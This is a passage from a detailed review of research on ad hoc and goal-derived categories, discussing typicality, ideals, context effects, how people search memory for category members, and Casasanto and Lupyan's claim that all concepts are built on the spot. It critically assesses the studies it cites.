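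This is good support for Barsalou's account, partly because nobody had to guess the ideals beforehand. It has two weaknesses. The researchers fitted the ideal direction to the typicality ratings and did not interpret it, so the test shows that typicality rises steadily in some direction, but not that the direction corresponds to the goal. They also collected the similarity data differently for the two types of category. People rated the similarity of pairs of members in taxonomic categories, but sorted the members of ad hoc categories into piles because items such as tissues and candy are hard to compare. This change of method could explain some of the difference between the two types.

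Like Barsalou in 1983, Voorspoels and colleagues assumed that everybody has much the same thing in mind, in this case the same ideal. Verheyen, Voorspoels and Storms (2015) dropped this assumption in *Inferring choice criteria with mixture IRT models*. Item-response theory (IRT) was developed for educational testing, where it places questions on a scale of difficulty. Verheyen and colleagues instead placed objects on a scale of how well they meet a criterion, so that people choose the better ones more often. In a "mixture" model, different groups of people can have different scales. The model accounted for differences in what individuals would select, so some of the disagreement about such categories probably comes from people using different criteria, not from careless judgment.

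### Tree experts and novices

The 1985 study found that ideals also influenced how good an example a member was in taxonomic categories, but always less than family resemblance did. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, found a case where family resemblance was not the stronger influence. They asked 24 Chicago-area tree experts and 20 students to rate how good an example of a tree each of 48 local species was. The experts were ten parks maintenance workers, nine landscapers and five taxonomists who mainly did research and teaching.

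Lynch and colleagues compared the ratings with several measures, three of which mattered for experts. They took each species' height from field guides. For resemblance, they used an earlier task in which the same experts had sorted the species into groups, and calculated each species' average closeness to the others. For weediness, they counted how many experts had put a species in a group they called weed trees, meaning trees that drop branches, clog gutters or spring up where nobody wants them. The table shows the size of the partial correlations with typicality.

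| | Height | Weediness | Resemblance to other trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experts | 0.54 | −0.59 | 0.35 |
| Maintenance workers | 0.26 | −0.55 | 0.31 |
| Landscapers | 0.57 | −0.45 | 0.22 |
| Taxonomists | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.09 |

Weediness explains about 35% of the variance and height about 29%, against 12% for resemblance. Lynch and colleagues report 59% and 54% for weediness and height, but those are the correlations (0.59 and 0.54) written as percentages, and a correlation has to be squared to give the share of variance. The ranking is the same either way, and leaving resemblance out of a combined prediction lowered the variance explained only from 69% to 65%.

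The taxonomists' sorting had a correlation of 0.97 with the scientific classification, so they knew better than any other group which trees are biologically alike. But they made almost no use of this knowledge when they judged which trees were good examples.

The students' ratings depended almost entirely on how familiar they were with a species (a partial correlation of 0.88). Barsalou found that familiarity does not predict typicality, but he used categories that his participants knew well, whereas many of the students had never heard of some of the trees. One exception was the Amur maple, which the students rated the best example of all although few had heard of it, probably because they assumed it was like other maples. The experts ranked the Amur maple, which grows to about 17 feet, 46th out of 48.

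Weediness fits Barsalou's account as a negative ideal that comes from people's goals, and what counts as a weed changes with those goals. Ecologists, who were not in Lynch and colleagues' study, regard the sugar maple as a destructive weed because it shades out oak seedlings, but the experts in the study ranked it second.

The experts' rankings look at least as much like a penalty for short trees as a reward for tall ones. The ten species they ranked highest average about 60 feet, all 48 average about 51, and the ten lowest average about 29. The two tallest species, the cottonwood and the little-leaf linden, came 29th and 22nd. The cottonwood is a weed tree, which would explain its rank, but no expert had called the linden one. Lynch and colleagues, however, concluded that the best examples were trees of extreme height, and reported that the correlation held over the full range of heights.

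They could not find a goal that height served either (shade was a possibility, but the experts rarely mentioned it), and suggested instead that height sets trees apart from shrubs and other plants. If so, family resemblance could explain the result, because Rosch and Mervis's definition also counts how far an item differs from rival categories, which the tree study's measure of resemblance left out. Weediness is therefore stronger evidence than height that ideals affect which trees people consider good examples.

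### Why ideals appear in taxonomic categories

People have goals that involve taxonomic categories as well as ad hoc ones. They eat vegetables, so they may consider a more nutritious vegetable a better example. City workers have to clear up after trees. Such goals should matter more to people who deal with a category regularly. Consistent with this, Lynch and colleagues describe a study in which the anthropologist Scott Atran compared American students with the Itzaj Maya of Guatemala, using pictures of 104 Central American birds. Both groups judged small perching birds most similar to other birds, and the students also considered them the truest birds. The Itzaj chose the wild turkey as the truest bird because it is beautiful and its meat is tasty.

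These results rule out a simple division in which resemblance organises taxonomic categories and ideals organise goal-derived ones. They also count against the idea that people use goals only when the members have nothing else in common, because trees share many properties and the experts still judged them partly by how much trouble they cause.

Ideals influence typicality in both ad hoc and taxonomic categories, while family resemblance influences it mainly in taxonomic ones. *Are There Kinds of Concepts?* (Medin, Lynch and Solomon, 2000) discusses three grounds for dividing concepts into kinds, which are their structure, the mental processes that use them, and their content. Ad hoc and taxonomic categories clearly differ in structure, since only taxonomic categories follow correlations among properties. The evidence on typicality gives much less reason to think that people judge the two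 by separate processes. People could compare items with a concept in the same way for both, giving different weight to ideals and common properties.

### Barr and Caplan's alternative

Barr and Caplan (1987), in *Category representations and their implications for category structure*, instead distinguished categories by the type of feature people use to represent them. An intrinsic feature is true of a thing by itself, such as having wings. An extrinsic feature is a relation between the thing and something else, such as being used by hunters. Barr and Caplan found that membership is more a matter of degree in categories represented mainly by extrinsic features. On this view, membership in goal-derived categories is a matter of degree more because usefulness for a goal is a relation than because the members are dissimilar.

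This account and Barsalou's mostly answer different questions. Barr and Caplan explain how graded a category is, and Barsalou explains which of its members are the best examples. The two accounts come closest to conflicting over Barsalou's 1983 finding that typicality varied as much in taxonomic categories as in ad hoc ones. But a category can have better and worse members and still have a sharp boundary, since even a penguin is definitely a bird. The way Barsalou selected members would also have hidden a difference in gradedness.

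Both intrinsic and extrinsic features seem able to serve as ideals. The experts' ratings followed height, which is intrinsic, and weediness, which is extrinsic, to a similar degree. The type of feature also does not predict which formal model will perform best. Weapons used for hunting and wedding gifts are both defined extrinsically, but the ideal model succeeded only with the gifts.

The studies of trees and of formal models don't refute Barr and Caplan's claim about boundaries, because they measured typicality and did not measure membership separately. The competing explanations are also hard to separate in everyday categories, since categories with extrinsic features usually also have dissimilar members and serve a goal. A decisive experiment would have people learn new categories that differ only in whether the defining feature is intrinsic or extrinsic, with the members equally similar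 in both, and then ask them both which items belong and which are the best examples.

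## How context changes a category's structure

Most of the typicality ratings described so far come from people who saw only the name of a category. In ordinary life, people encounter things in particular situations. A situation can change which properties of a thing they think of, so that they think of a basketball floating when they are beside a lake but not on a court. It can also change which members seem the best examples and which things count as members. These changes are separate. For example, milk may be a better example of a drink than tea in one setting and a worse one in another, but both are always drinks.

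### Which properties come to mind

*Context-Independent and Context-Dependent Information in Concepts* (Barsalou, 1982) divides the properties people know about a thing into two types. Context-independent properties come to mind whenever a person uses the word for it, while context-dependent properties come to mind only when the situation makes them relevant. The word "basketball" always makes people think of something round, but they may not think about it floating until someone needs help in the water.

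In Barsalou's first experiment, people read a sentence, then saw a property and decided as quickly as possible whether it was true of the thing the sentence was about. Only some of the sentences made the property relevant. For example, people judged whether a roof can be walked on after reading about a roof that creaked under a repairman, or about one that somebody had renovated before the rainy season. They were faster after the relevant sentence. For properties like the smell of a skunk, people were just as fast after a sentence about a skunk sitting under a tree as after one that made the smell relevant.

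The missing advantage could mean that the smell was already fully in mind, or only that people could not answer any faster. Barsalou's second experiment avoids this problem because it measured similarity ratings instead of speed. Telling people the category raised their similarity ratings for members of an ad hoc category, such as a raccoon and a snake considered as pets. It did not raise ratings for members of taxonomic categories, presumably because people already had the members' shared properties in mind.

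This partly explains where the weights on properties come from, which Tversky's formula left open. For example, being irreplaceable is a context-dependent property of a photograph album, and a fire brings it to mind. But this account does not explain how people know which properties a fire makes relevant.

People also vary in which properties they think of when they have no context. Dieciuc and Folstein report that when people listed the properties of a category, only 40% of one person's list appeared in another's. When the same people repeated the task two weeks later, each person's two lists overlapped by 67%. These figures probably understate the overlap in what people have in mind, since a person can think of a property without writing it down. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that a word brings the same fixed set of properties to mind each time. Truman and Kutas (2024)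 describe a simple alternative in which people know many features of a thing and different contexts activate different subsets.

### Sentences that change the ranking

Roth and Shoben (1983), in *The Effect of Context on the Structure of Categories*, tested whether a single sentence could change which members of a category are typical. In one experiment, people read a sentence about a bird and then the sentence "Mary was very fond of ducks". They read the second sentence fastest if the first said the bird was swimming, more slowly if it said only that Mary watched the bird all day, and slowest if it said the bird was on a telephone wire. People read about typical birds faster than atypical ones only after the neutral sentence, in which Mary watched the bird.

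Reading times are not conclusive, because the word "swimming" might bring ducks to mind by association without changing the category of birds. Roth and Shoben also collected ratings. People read a sentence in which two secretaries gossiped over a beverage during their midmorning break, and rated how well various drinks fitted their idea of what "beverage" referred to. Coffee and tea, which are not especially typical beverages otherwise, became much more typical.

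A sentence can change how people rank a category's members even when the best example stays the same. Roth and Shoben used two sentences for which coffee was the best beverage, one about a secretary on a morning break and one about a truck driver having a doughnut. Tea came ahead of milk for the secretary, but milk came ahead of tea for the truck driver. Reading times showed the same reversal. If a sentence only picked out a new best example, and people ranked everything else by its similarity to that example, tea should have come ahead of milk both times.

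Roth and Shoben concluded that context restructures a category completely, and that typicality without context does not predict typicality in context. The reversal alone does not require such a strong conclusion, as an idea discussed by Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, makes clear. Suppose that tea, coffee and milk lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 2, and that the best possible drink for the occasion can lie anywhere on it:

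| Position of the ideal drink | Distance to tea | Distance to coffee | Distance to milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (secretary) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.1 (truck driver) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A small shift in the ideal reverses the order of tea and milk, even though the positions of the drinks stay the same. Medin and Shoben objected that this account does not predict where the ideal will move, and that it would fail if an occasion such as teatime made tea and milk more alike than coffee and milk. Both objections are reasonable, but the second concerns a case that Roth and Shoben did not test.

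Scott's more basic objection was that people who read about the secretaries may have rated drinks as examples of a different category, such as beverages that secretaries drink in the morning. If so, the sentence led them to form a narrower category and left their concept of a beverage unchanged. Roth and Shoben's instructions encourage this interpretation because the instructions asked what the word referred to in that sentence. We can't tell from ratings alone whether a person has changed a familiar category or made a new one out of it. Either way, people can work out new typicality rankings on the spot for a situation they have just read about.

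### Adjectives that change the ranking

Adding an adjective also narrows a category, and Medin and Shoben used this to test a precise theory, Edward Smith and Daniel Osherson's modification model. The model represents a noun as a list of dimensions, with "votes" for each dimension's possible values. In one illustration, the colour of an apple has 25 votes for red and 5 for green. For "red apple", the model moves all 30 votes to red and doubles the weight of colour, but leaves shape and texture unchanged. An item's typicality is its similarity to the resulting list, calculated with a formula equivalent to Tversky's.

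The model predicts that if metal spoons are more typical spoons than wooden ones, they are also more typical large spoons, because "large" changes only the votes for size. Medin and Shoben had 25 students rate such combinations for twenty nouns. The table shows the average ratings for spoons, where higher numbers mean more typical.

| | Wooden | Metal |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 7.14 | 4.68 |
| Small | 2.44 | 7.44 |

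Metal spoons were much better examples of small spoons, but wooden spoons were better examples of large ones. This is probably because people stir pots with wooden spoons and eat with metal ones, so "large" brings cooking spoons to mind. Predictions of this kind failed for 19 of the 20 nouns. Across the six related predictions Medin and Shoben derived from the model, 63% of the results were the opposite of what was predicted, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

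Medin and Shoben chose adjectives they expected to go together, such as busy and paved for streets, so the experiment does not show how often the model would fail for adjectives picked at random. But it shows that people use what they know about the world when they narrow a category. Medin and Shoben thought that people could not have stored all the necessary connections in advance. For example, larger animals often live longer than smaller ones, but large dogs tend to die younger than small dogs. They suggested that people recall particular examples and work out the connections from those.

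In a second experiment, 46 students saw three adjectives with the same noun and chose the two combinations that were most alike. In the best-known result, people judged grey hair to be more like white hair than black hair, but grey clouds to be more like black clouds than white ones. Medin and Shoben explained this by noting that white and grey hair are both signs of age, while grey and black clouds are both signs of a storm.

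The evidence for this famous example is weaker than the evidence for the general effect. Eleven of the fifteen students who judged hair put white with grey, but only eight of the fourteen who judged clouds put grey with black. In 13 of the 16 sets of adjectives, changing the noun shifted the choices by at least 20 percentage points, and the overall effect was highly significant.

### How stable typicality is without a context

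In the chapter *The Instability of Graded Structure*, Barsalou (1987) drew on several years of his own experiments to question whether people have a stable default ranking of how typical a category's members are. If they did, context effects would matter less. In twenty groups of raters, the average correlation between one person's typicality ratings and another's ranged from 0.30 to 0.60.

Rosch had reported correlations above 0.90, but those were between group averages. With the 209 raters in her 1975 study, the average ratings of two halves of the group would correlate at 0.90 even if individual raters correlated with each other at only about 0.08.

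Barsalou also had people rate the same items twice, from an hour to a month apart. A blogger's notes on the chapter, Academic Logbook's *Barsalou* (2012), give the correlation between each person's two sets of ratings as 0.92 after an hour, 0.87 after a day and about 0.80 after a week or more. Scott's summary gives an average of 0.80 for all delays longer than an hour.

If two people had the same ranking in mind and differed only through carelessness or passing mood, they would agree with each other about as well as each agrees with their own earlier ranking, at around 0.80. They agree at only 0.30 to 0.60, so their disagreement must also come from differences that last for weeks.

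Scott thought the changes over time were less serious than they looked. Barsalou had found that people were consistent about very typical and very atypical members and changed their minds mostly about those in between. This could come from the rating scale, since someone who always gives a robin 7 and a penguin 1 can still vary in the middle. Barsalou later found that people were more consistent when they ranked items than when they rated them, which supports this explanation. People also vary more when they have to produce answers. In studies by Francis Bellezza, people listed a category's members twice, a week apart, and each person's two lists overlapped at 0.69. When they listed properties, the overlap was only about 0.50.

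### Other people's points of view

Barsalou and Daniel Sewell (1984) had American students rate typicality from the point of view of someone else, such as a French person, a Chinese person, a hippie or a housewife. The students rated robins and sparrows as typical birds from an American point of view, and swans and peacocks as typical from a Chinese one. Students who took the same point of view agreed with one another, but those who took different points of view agreed little.

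The experiment shows that people can produce a new and fairly consistent ranking on request, including for a taxonomic category whose usual ranking they know well. The students were guessing, so their rankings aren't evidence of which birds Chinese people consider typical.

Taking another point of view does not always change typicality. Dieciuc and Folstein describe an experiment by Kim and Murphy (2011) that used descriptions of objects such as an addictive and a non-addictive cigarette. People changed their answers about which cigarette was ideal when they took different points of view, such as that of a smoker or a company selling kits for quitting, but not their answers about which was typical. This may be compatible with cases where point of view does change typicality, such as rankings of birds. Different birds are common in different countries, so taking the point of view of someone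 from another country gives people a reason to change their ranking. A smoker and someone selling kits for quitting want different things from a cigarette, but they know the same facts about what cigarettes are like.

### What a situation adds

In *The Situated Nature of Concepts* (2006), Wenchi Yeh and Barsalou reviewed how situations affect many kinds of task. They argued that people store a concept together with the settings in which they have used it, so thinking of a thing tends to bring back a setting, and thinking of a setting tends to bring back the things found there. Their review includes these average correlations between typicality ratings, which Barsalou had published in 1993.

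| | No situation given | Situation given |
|---|---|---|
| Between two people | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Same person, two weeks apart | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Stating a situation made judgements more stable. On Yeh and Barsalou's account, people who see only the word "bird" disagree partly because they imagine different settings, such as a garden or a zoo. This would also explain why agreement between people rose more than each person's consistency from one occasion to the next, since the same person probably imagines much the same setting each time.

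A definite situation may also raise the correlations between people's ratings simply because it makes some members obviously right and others obviously wrong. Correlations rise when the items being rated differ more. For example, nearly everyone would rank chickens ahead of flamingos as farmyard birds, whatever birds they had pictured before. Experimenters could check this by choosing items whose typicality varies as much without the situation as with it.

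### Evidence for a stable core

In their review, Dieciuc and Folstein try to reconcile these findings with evidence that typicality is stable. They distinguish structural typicality, which reflects how people store knowledge of which properties go together, from functional typicality, which reflects how well an item fits the current situation. They compare this to a kitchen, where large and small plates are always in the same cupboard but a particular meal may need small plates and bowls.

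The best evidence for the stable part of a category's structure comes from semantic dementia, a disease in which people gradually lose their knowledge of what things are. Patients lose atypical members first and fill the gaps with typical properties. They may fail to recognise a penguin as a bird, draw a rhinoceros without its horn, or give a duck four legs. The same pattern appears in tasks with words and with pictures, which suggests that it comes from stored knowledge rather than from any one task. Healthy volunteers also became slower to name pictures of atypical things after magnetic pulses temporarily disrupted the front of the temporal lobe, the area this disease damages.

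Patients with a different condition, semantic aphasia, do well on some tasks and badly on others that require the same knowledge. Dieciuc and Folstein infer that these patients still have the knowledge but have trouble selecting the part a task needs. Together, the two conditions are good evidence that storing and selecting knowledge depend on different parts of the brain.

Scott's own study is weaker evidence for stability. One group rated items in booklets that listed twenty members of a category on each page, while another saw items one at a time on a screen, mixed with items from nine other categories. For the four categories that both groups rated, the groups' average ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95. But the experiment changed only the neighbouring items, not the situation, and these are again group averages. Individuals agreed with each other slightly less on the screen (0.39) than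 in the booklets (0.46). Scott attributed this to ambiguous words, such as "fish", which can mean an animal or a food. If that is right, the list on the page had helped people decide what the word covered, which is itself an effect of context.

Dieciuc and Folstein suggest that people rely on structural typicality when they know little about the situation and on functional typicality when they know a lot. They acknowledge two results that do not fit, one of which is that tree experts judged typicality partly by weediness even though nobody had given them a situation. They reply that experience may lead experts to think of the same situations every time. This is plausible, but the account becomes hard to refute if any unexpected influence of goals can be explained by a situation the rater imagined. They propose testing the account by having people rate typicality while doing something distracting,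 such as counting down in threes. This should make it harder to imagine situations, so if the account is right, people should agree more.

The other difficult result concerns the N400, an electrical response in the brain that is larger when a word's meaning is harder to access. Federmeier and Kutas (1999) had people read about a hotel whose driveway was planted with rows of trees or flowers to make it look like a tropical resort. The expected word, "palms", produced a small response and "tulips" a large one. The response to "pines" was in between, though pines suit a tropical resort no better than tulips do. On Dieciuc and Folstein's account, other trees should have less of an advantage over words like "tulips" when the sentence points strongly to one word. Instead, the response to words like "pines" was smaller in such sentences than in less specific ones. The context seems to have made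 the whole category easier to access, including members that did not fit.

### Where the boundary falls

The experiments on beverages, spoons and birds measured how good an example each item was. Caplan and Barr (1988), in *A Comparison of Context Effects for Typicality and Category Membership Ratings*, asked whether context affects membership as much. They gave 31 adults pairs of items from ten categories, along with sentences that favoured one item or the other. For boats, a sentence about boys exploring a stream favoured a raft, and one about cars that had to reach an island favoured a ferry. People rated each item from 1 to 7, once for how good an example it was and once for how clearly it was a member.

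Caplan and Barr counted how often a person's ranking of two items reversed when the context changed. The order reversed in 77% of cases when people rated typicality, but in only 37% when they rated membership. For example, a raft is a poor example of a boat for taking cars to an island, but it is still a boat.

The 37% counts every reversal, including a change from 7 and 6 to 6 and 7, so it is not the share of cases in which an item stopped being a member. Ties did not count, and they are more likely when both items are clearly members, so the two percentages do not directly compare the size of the changes. The result is still good evidence that the ranking can change much more easily than the boundary, and studies of typicality should not be taken as evidence that context changes which items belong.

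Context affected membership most in categories that depend on relations between things, as Barr and Caplan's earlier distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic features predicts. If a tool is anything that people use to make something, driftwood on a beach becomes a tool when somebody draws in the sand with it, even though the definition of a tool stays the same. Membership ratings reversed more often in more relational categories, with a correlation of 0.67 across the ten categories. Caplan and Barr noted that they might have accidentally written stronger contexts for the more relational categories.

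Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006) also found boundaries hard to move when they had people classify things for either a technical or a practical purpose. Instructions about the purpose made a significant difference only in one condition, which also implied a particular situation. Dieciuc and Folstein give the example of a department store, where people were less likely to count a television as furniture because the store would keep it with the electrical goods. Even this result may reflect where people expect a store to put a television more than what they consider furniture.

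## How people build a category for a goal

In the experiments on context, researchers gave people a category and varied the situation, but someone with a goal often has to make the category first. Barsalou's fullest account of how people do this is *Deriving Categories to Achieve Goals* (1991), and his OECS entry illustrates it with planning a holiday.

### Planning a holiday

The account starts from a frame, which is a person's general knowledge of a kind of event in the form of attributes that can take different values. The frame for a trip has attributes such as location, transport and things to pack. To make a plan, a person must find a value for each attribute, such as Inverness for the location.

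The frame alone would allow any location in the world, so the person adds constraints and optimisations. A constraint is a condition that a value must meet, such as being reachable by train. An optimisation is something the person wants as much or as little of as possible, such as stops along the way. Adding both turns "location" into "location I can reach by train with as few stops as possible". This refined attribute is the concept of a new category. The person uses it to find candidates and then chooses one.

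In Barsalou's example, a traveller from Glasgow ends up with a category containing Inverness, London, Brussels and Paris. The table below adds Reykjavik and counts changes of train as stops.

| | Reachable by train? | Changes of train |
|---|---|---|
| Inverness | Yes | 0 |
| London | Yes | 0 |
| Brussels | Yes | 1 |
| Paris | Yes | 1 |
| Reykjavik | No | – |

Here the constraint sets the boundary of the category by ruling out Reykjavik. Dublin, which takes a train and a ferry, would be an unclear case. The optimisation ranks the places inside the boundary, much as closeness to an ideal predicted typicality in Barsalou's 1985 study. An expired passport would add a constraint that removes Brussels and Paris but leaves the others in the same order. If the traveller cares about warm July weather instead of an easy journey, the same four places remain, but Paris probably moves to the top.

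The values of different attributes also have to fit together. Barsalou's *Categories at the interface of cognition and action* (2021) describes ad hoc categories as supplying coordinated patterns of values for a frame. A traveller who has settled on Inverness should pack a raincoat but does not need a passport, so a choice from one category constrains choices from another. The category "things to pack" also connects the plan to the world by leading from an attribute in the traveller's mind to a particular shirt, toothbrush and book.

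### Concepts that come before their examples

In the 1991 account, people form the concept first and then look for members. A traveller can form the category of places within easy reach by train without having visited any of them. Such a category may even turn out to have no members, as with warm beaches within an hour of Glasgow, so people can't have learned it from examples. Standard theories of category learning describe the reverse process. A child sees robins, pigeons and hawks, notices that they share feathers, wings and beaks, and gradually forms the concept of a bird.

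The contrast is clearest for a person making a plan, though even planners presumably learn what a trip involves from earlier trips. Listeners also often have to infer a category from examples. The OECS entry describes research by linguists who detect ad hoc categories in texts from lists and from expressions such as "and stuff" or "or whatever". Someone who says "bring sun cream, a hat and stuff" names two members and leaves the listener to infer the rest. The situation helps the listener, just as reading a story helped students find labels for Barsalou's sets of items.

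### Generate and test

A person who has formed the concept still has to find its members, without the strong associations that an established category provides. Barsalou suggested in 1983 that people generate candidates from categories they already know and test whether each one belongs. To find restaurants for watching a sunset, someone might think of the local Indian restaurants, then the local seafood restaurants, and check whether each one faces west and has large windows and a clear view.

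This can be slow, because many candidates fail. If a person knows thirty restaurants and three have a good view of the sunset, they have to test about ten for each member they find. That would help explain why Barsalou's students listed fewer members of ad hoc categories than of taxonomic ones in fifteen seconds. Some unfamiliar categories should still be easy to list because nearly every candidate passes, such as things that have a smell, which Sôro's students in Lisbon listed readily.

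The procedure works best when it is obvious where to look for candidates. A person listing restaurants to watch a sunset in can start with restaurants, but things to save from a fire belong to many kinds, so it is less clear where to start looking.

### How people say they find members

Anthony studied how people think of members of a category. She reasoned that someone listing things to stand on to change a light bulb might remember changing one and think of the chair they used, or might work out that the object must be tall enough, strong enough and close at hand. After each category in her listing study, the fifty students wrote down how they had thought of their answers. Three judges sorted these reports by whether the student had recalled experience, used knowledge of kinds and properties, or had no particular strategy. The table shows the results for six of the ten categories, as percentages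 of the reports that fitted this scheme.

| | Experience | Kinds and properties | No strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 67 | 16 | 17 |
| Vehicles | 36 | 40 | 25 |
| Things people keep in their pockets | 83 | 10 | 7 |
| Excuses for arriving late | 69 | 10 | 22 |
| Animals found on the Galápagos | 24 | 67 | 9 |
| Things sold on the Russian black market | 32 | 65 | 4 |

For familiar goals, the students mostly remembered occasions. Anthony thought they might have considered whether things are practical to carry in a pocket, but they rarely mentioned this. They relied mainly on kinds and properties only when they had little experience of the category. The construction Barsalou described therefore seems most necessary when a person lacks relevant memories. For example, someone who remembers the last wedding they went to does not have to work out that people bring cameras.

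However, students used remembering about as often for fruit as for excuses, so it is not specific to ad hoc categories. Anthony's second study produced much the same pattern, even among students who saw reworded names that did not mention people and so did not prompt them to think of themselves.

People can be wrong about how they arrived at an answer, and Anthony did not test the percentages statistically because many students reported several strategies. But there is good reason to think the students did not invent their explanations by looking back over their lists. Anthony describes a 1985 study by Walker and Kintsch in which people listed the members of a category and later sorted their own answers into groups. They formed 86% of these groups by kind, such as small cars or foreign cars, although 77% of the clusters in their original lists had come from personal cues, such as friends'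 cars. Students inventing an explanation afterwards would probably have described kinds too. Some of their reports were also too odd to be convenient guesses. For example, one student said he or she found names of birds by recalling the boats of rival sailors.

### Testing models of memory search

Hambric, Jones and Kumar (2025), in *Lexical Search Dynamics in Taxonomic, Thematic, and Ad hoc Categories*, analyzed the members people listed for six categories. Participants had one minute per category to type as many as they could. Two categories were taxonomic (animals and occupations), two were ad hoc (excuses for being late and things to rescue from a burning home), and two were thematic, meaning that their members play different parts in one scene (things at the beach and things in a classroom). The researchers kept only lists with at least four valid answers, leaving 501 to 616 lists per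 category.

People listed an estimated seven fewer members per list for ad hoc categories than for taxonomic ones. Typing may explain some of the gap, because an excuse is usually a phrase and an animal is usually one word. Barsalou had left two categories out of his own timed test for this reason. But there were only 501 usable lists for excuses, compared with 616 for the classroom. If many people gave fewer than four excuses, leaving out their lists made the gap look smaller than it was.

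Hambric and colleagues then tested models of how people get from one answer to the next. When people list animals, they tend to name several related ones, such as hyena and zebra, before switching to another group. The models treat this as a kind of foraging, in which an animal feeds in one patch until the food runs low and then moves on. Within a group, a word is more likely to come next if it is common and similar in meaning to the previous word. Some versions also include similarity of sound. The researchers measured similarity of meaning with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a language model that turns a word or phrase into a list of 512 numbers.

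They scored each model by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure of fit that penalises models with more adjustable settings. The table gives the best model's median improvement over a model that chose answers at random.

| Category | Type | Improvement in BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Taxonomic | 69.72 |
| Occupations | Taxonomic | 32.21 |
| Things in a classroom | Thematic | 18.52 |
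| Things at the beach | Thematic | 16.12 |
| Things to rescue from a burning home | Ad hoc | 9.23 |
| Excuses for being late | Ad hoc | 3.03 |

An improvement of d means the model makes the list roughly exp(d/2) times as probable as random choice does. This is about 10¹⁵ times for animals, 100 times for the burning home and only 4.5 times for excuses. Longer lists tend to score higher because the scores add up over a list. But the animal score is 23 times the excuse score, and every list of excuses had at least four answers, so length alone could explain the difference only if people had typed more than ninety animals in a minute.

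Hambric and colleagues thought the poor fit came from the measure of similarity, so it does not mean that people search ad hoc categories at random. "Snow storm" and "ice storm" scored 0.64, but "slept in" and "forgot to set alarm" scored only 0.24, although they are clearly connected as excuses for being late. People also moved from one excuse to another by keeping part of the phrase, as in "missed bus" and "missed train". A model that represents how well things serve the same goal might predict their answers much better.

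For the same reason, the study provides little evidence on whether people search ad hoc categories in smaller or looser groups. Hambric and colleagues had expected people to switch groups more often in categories without a clear hierarchy. After allowing for list length, they found slightly fewer switches in ad hoc categories than in taxonomic ones. But the program identified switches largely from the same similarity scores, which are least reliable for ad hoc categories. The study also used only two categories of each type, and categories of the same type often differed as much as the types did.

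### When a category stops being ad hoc

With practice, people should be able to recall a category's members without generating and testing them, because the associations grow stronger. Things to sell at a garage sale are an ad hoc category for someone holding their first sale, but an established one after several more. A new camper's packing list changes the same way.

Brian Ross and Barsalou tested this with a method developed by Alba and colleagues (1980). In the original experiments, people studied three to nine members of each of several taxonomic categories, supposedly to recall them later. The researchers then asked without warning how many there had been in each category. People's estimates followed the true numbers closely. Alba and colleagues concluded that each word automatically brought its category to mind, which gave people a sort of count.

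In Ross and Barsalou's study, people's estimates for ad hoc categories at first did not follow the true numbers at all. After a week of repeatedly using the categories, people were as accurate as they were with taxonomic ones. This is a good test because the question was a surprise, so people had no reason to count. But Barsalou cited the study only as work in progress and gave no figures. The result would also be more convincing if it held for members that people had not practised with, since they may only have learned to connect particular words with a label.

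Conversely, children do badly with taxonomic categories at least partly because these are not yet well established in their memory, according to a 1982 dissertation by Horton that Barsalou cites.

Other goal-derived categories besides food have become familiar enough to get their own words. Buyer, seller, merchandise and payment all name attributes in the frame for buying, and almost anything can be merchandise. Anthony's example is things to give someone on their birthday, which are called birthday presents.

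So a researcher cannot tell from the label alone whether a category is ad hoc for the people in a study. Hambric and colleagues chose excuses for being late as a category that people were unlikely to have in memory already. Yet most of the reports from Anthony's students about a nearly identical category described experience, probably because many students have often made excuses.

### Creativity and problem solving

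People can also start with an object and look for goals it could serve. A chair, for example, can be a gift, something to stand on or emergency firewood. In the Unusual Uses Test, a long-established test of creativity, people get the name of an object and list as many uses for it as they can. Those who give more uses, and more original ones, score higher. Barsalou pointed out that each use puts the object into another category, so the test measures part of what people do when they form ad hoc categories. It does not measure how people start with a goal and find objects for it, as they do when planning.

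Evangelia Chrysikou's *When Shoes Become Hammers* (2006) showed that training in goal-derived categorisation improves problem solving. As the title suggests, someone without a hammer can use a shoe once they think of it as a thing that can hit nails. A training effect is better evidence for the link than a correlation between creativity and problem solving, since able people may do well at both. But it doesn't by itself show that categories are responsible, because the same practice could make people less attached to their first idea.

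### Why some properties matter to a goal

Neither generate-and-test nor the 1991 account explains how a goal selects the properties that matter. Barsalou's 1983 paper describes how people can build a concept once they have the properties. They can add a property to a familiar concept, as in a desk with a large surface, or remove one, as in a salad without dressing. They can also start from properties alone, such as being flammable and near a heat source, and look for things that have them. But twenty properties can be combined in more than a million ways, and nearly all of the resulting categories would be useless for any given goal.

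A frame narrows the choice. Someone planning a trip needs a location, so they think about places and not about animals or tools. The frame does not require the place to be reachable by train, but the traveller might add that constraint to save money or avoid flying. This raises the question of how people apply their other goals to the plan. Those goals can also conflict, as when the journey with the fewest stops is the most expensive, and a list of optimisations does not determine which goal should take priority.

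People building a category for a goal have to work out which properties matter, and these may not be the ones most closely associated with the situation. Flammability is closely associated with fire, and it is the right property for someone trying to prevent one. But someone escaping from a burning house needs to think about what is irreplaceable. They have to reason that the fire will destroy whatever they leave behind, that they can carry only a few things, and that they can buy another stereo but not another album of family photographs. This reasoning depends on knowing what fires do and what money can buy, as well as on what the person cares about.

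In 1983, Barsalou expected a theory of problem solving to explain how people construct ad hoc categories. In his 2026 OECS entry, he still lists the spontaneous construction of these categories as an unsolved problem and writes that computational models of the process would be a significant contribution.

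## The dispute over whether all concepts are made on the spot

How people construct ad hoc categories would matter even more if they constructed every concept that way, as Casasanto and Lupyan (2011) suggested in *Ad hoc cognition*. On this view, people build every concept, category and word meaning afresh each time they use it, and the stability of concepts is an illusion. Casasanto and Lupyan gave the full argument in a 2015 chapter, *All Concepts Are Ad Hoc Concepts*.

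### Casasanto and Lupyan's case

Casasanto and Lupyan asked how people could use concepts so flexibly if concepts were stable. They argue that when someone hears or reads the word "dog," cues in the situation activate a temporary network of stored information, not a ready-made package of knowledge. In their view, that network is the concept, and it exists only while the person is using it.

They distinguish three sources of variation:

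- A person's brain activity is always changing, so a concept shifts even during a single use.
- The physical, social and linguistic surroundings differ from one use to the next.
- People with different bodies, languages and cultures have different experience to draw on.

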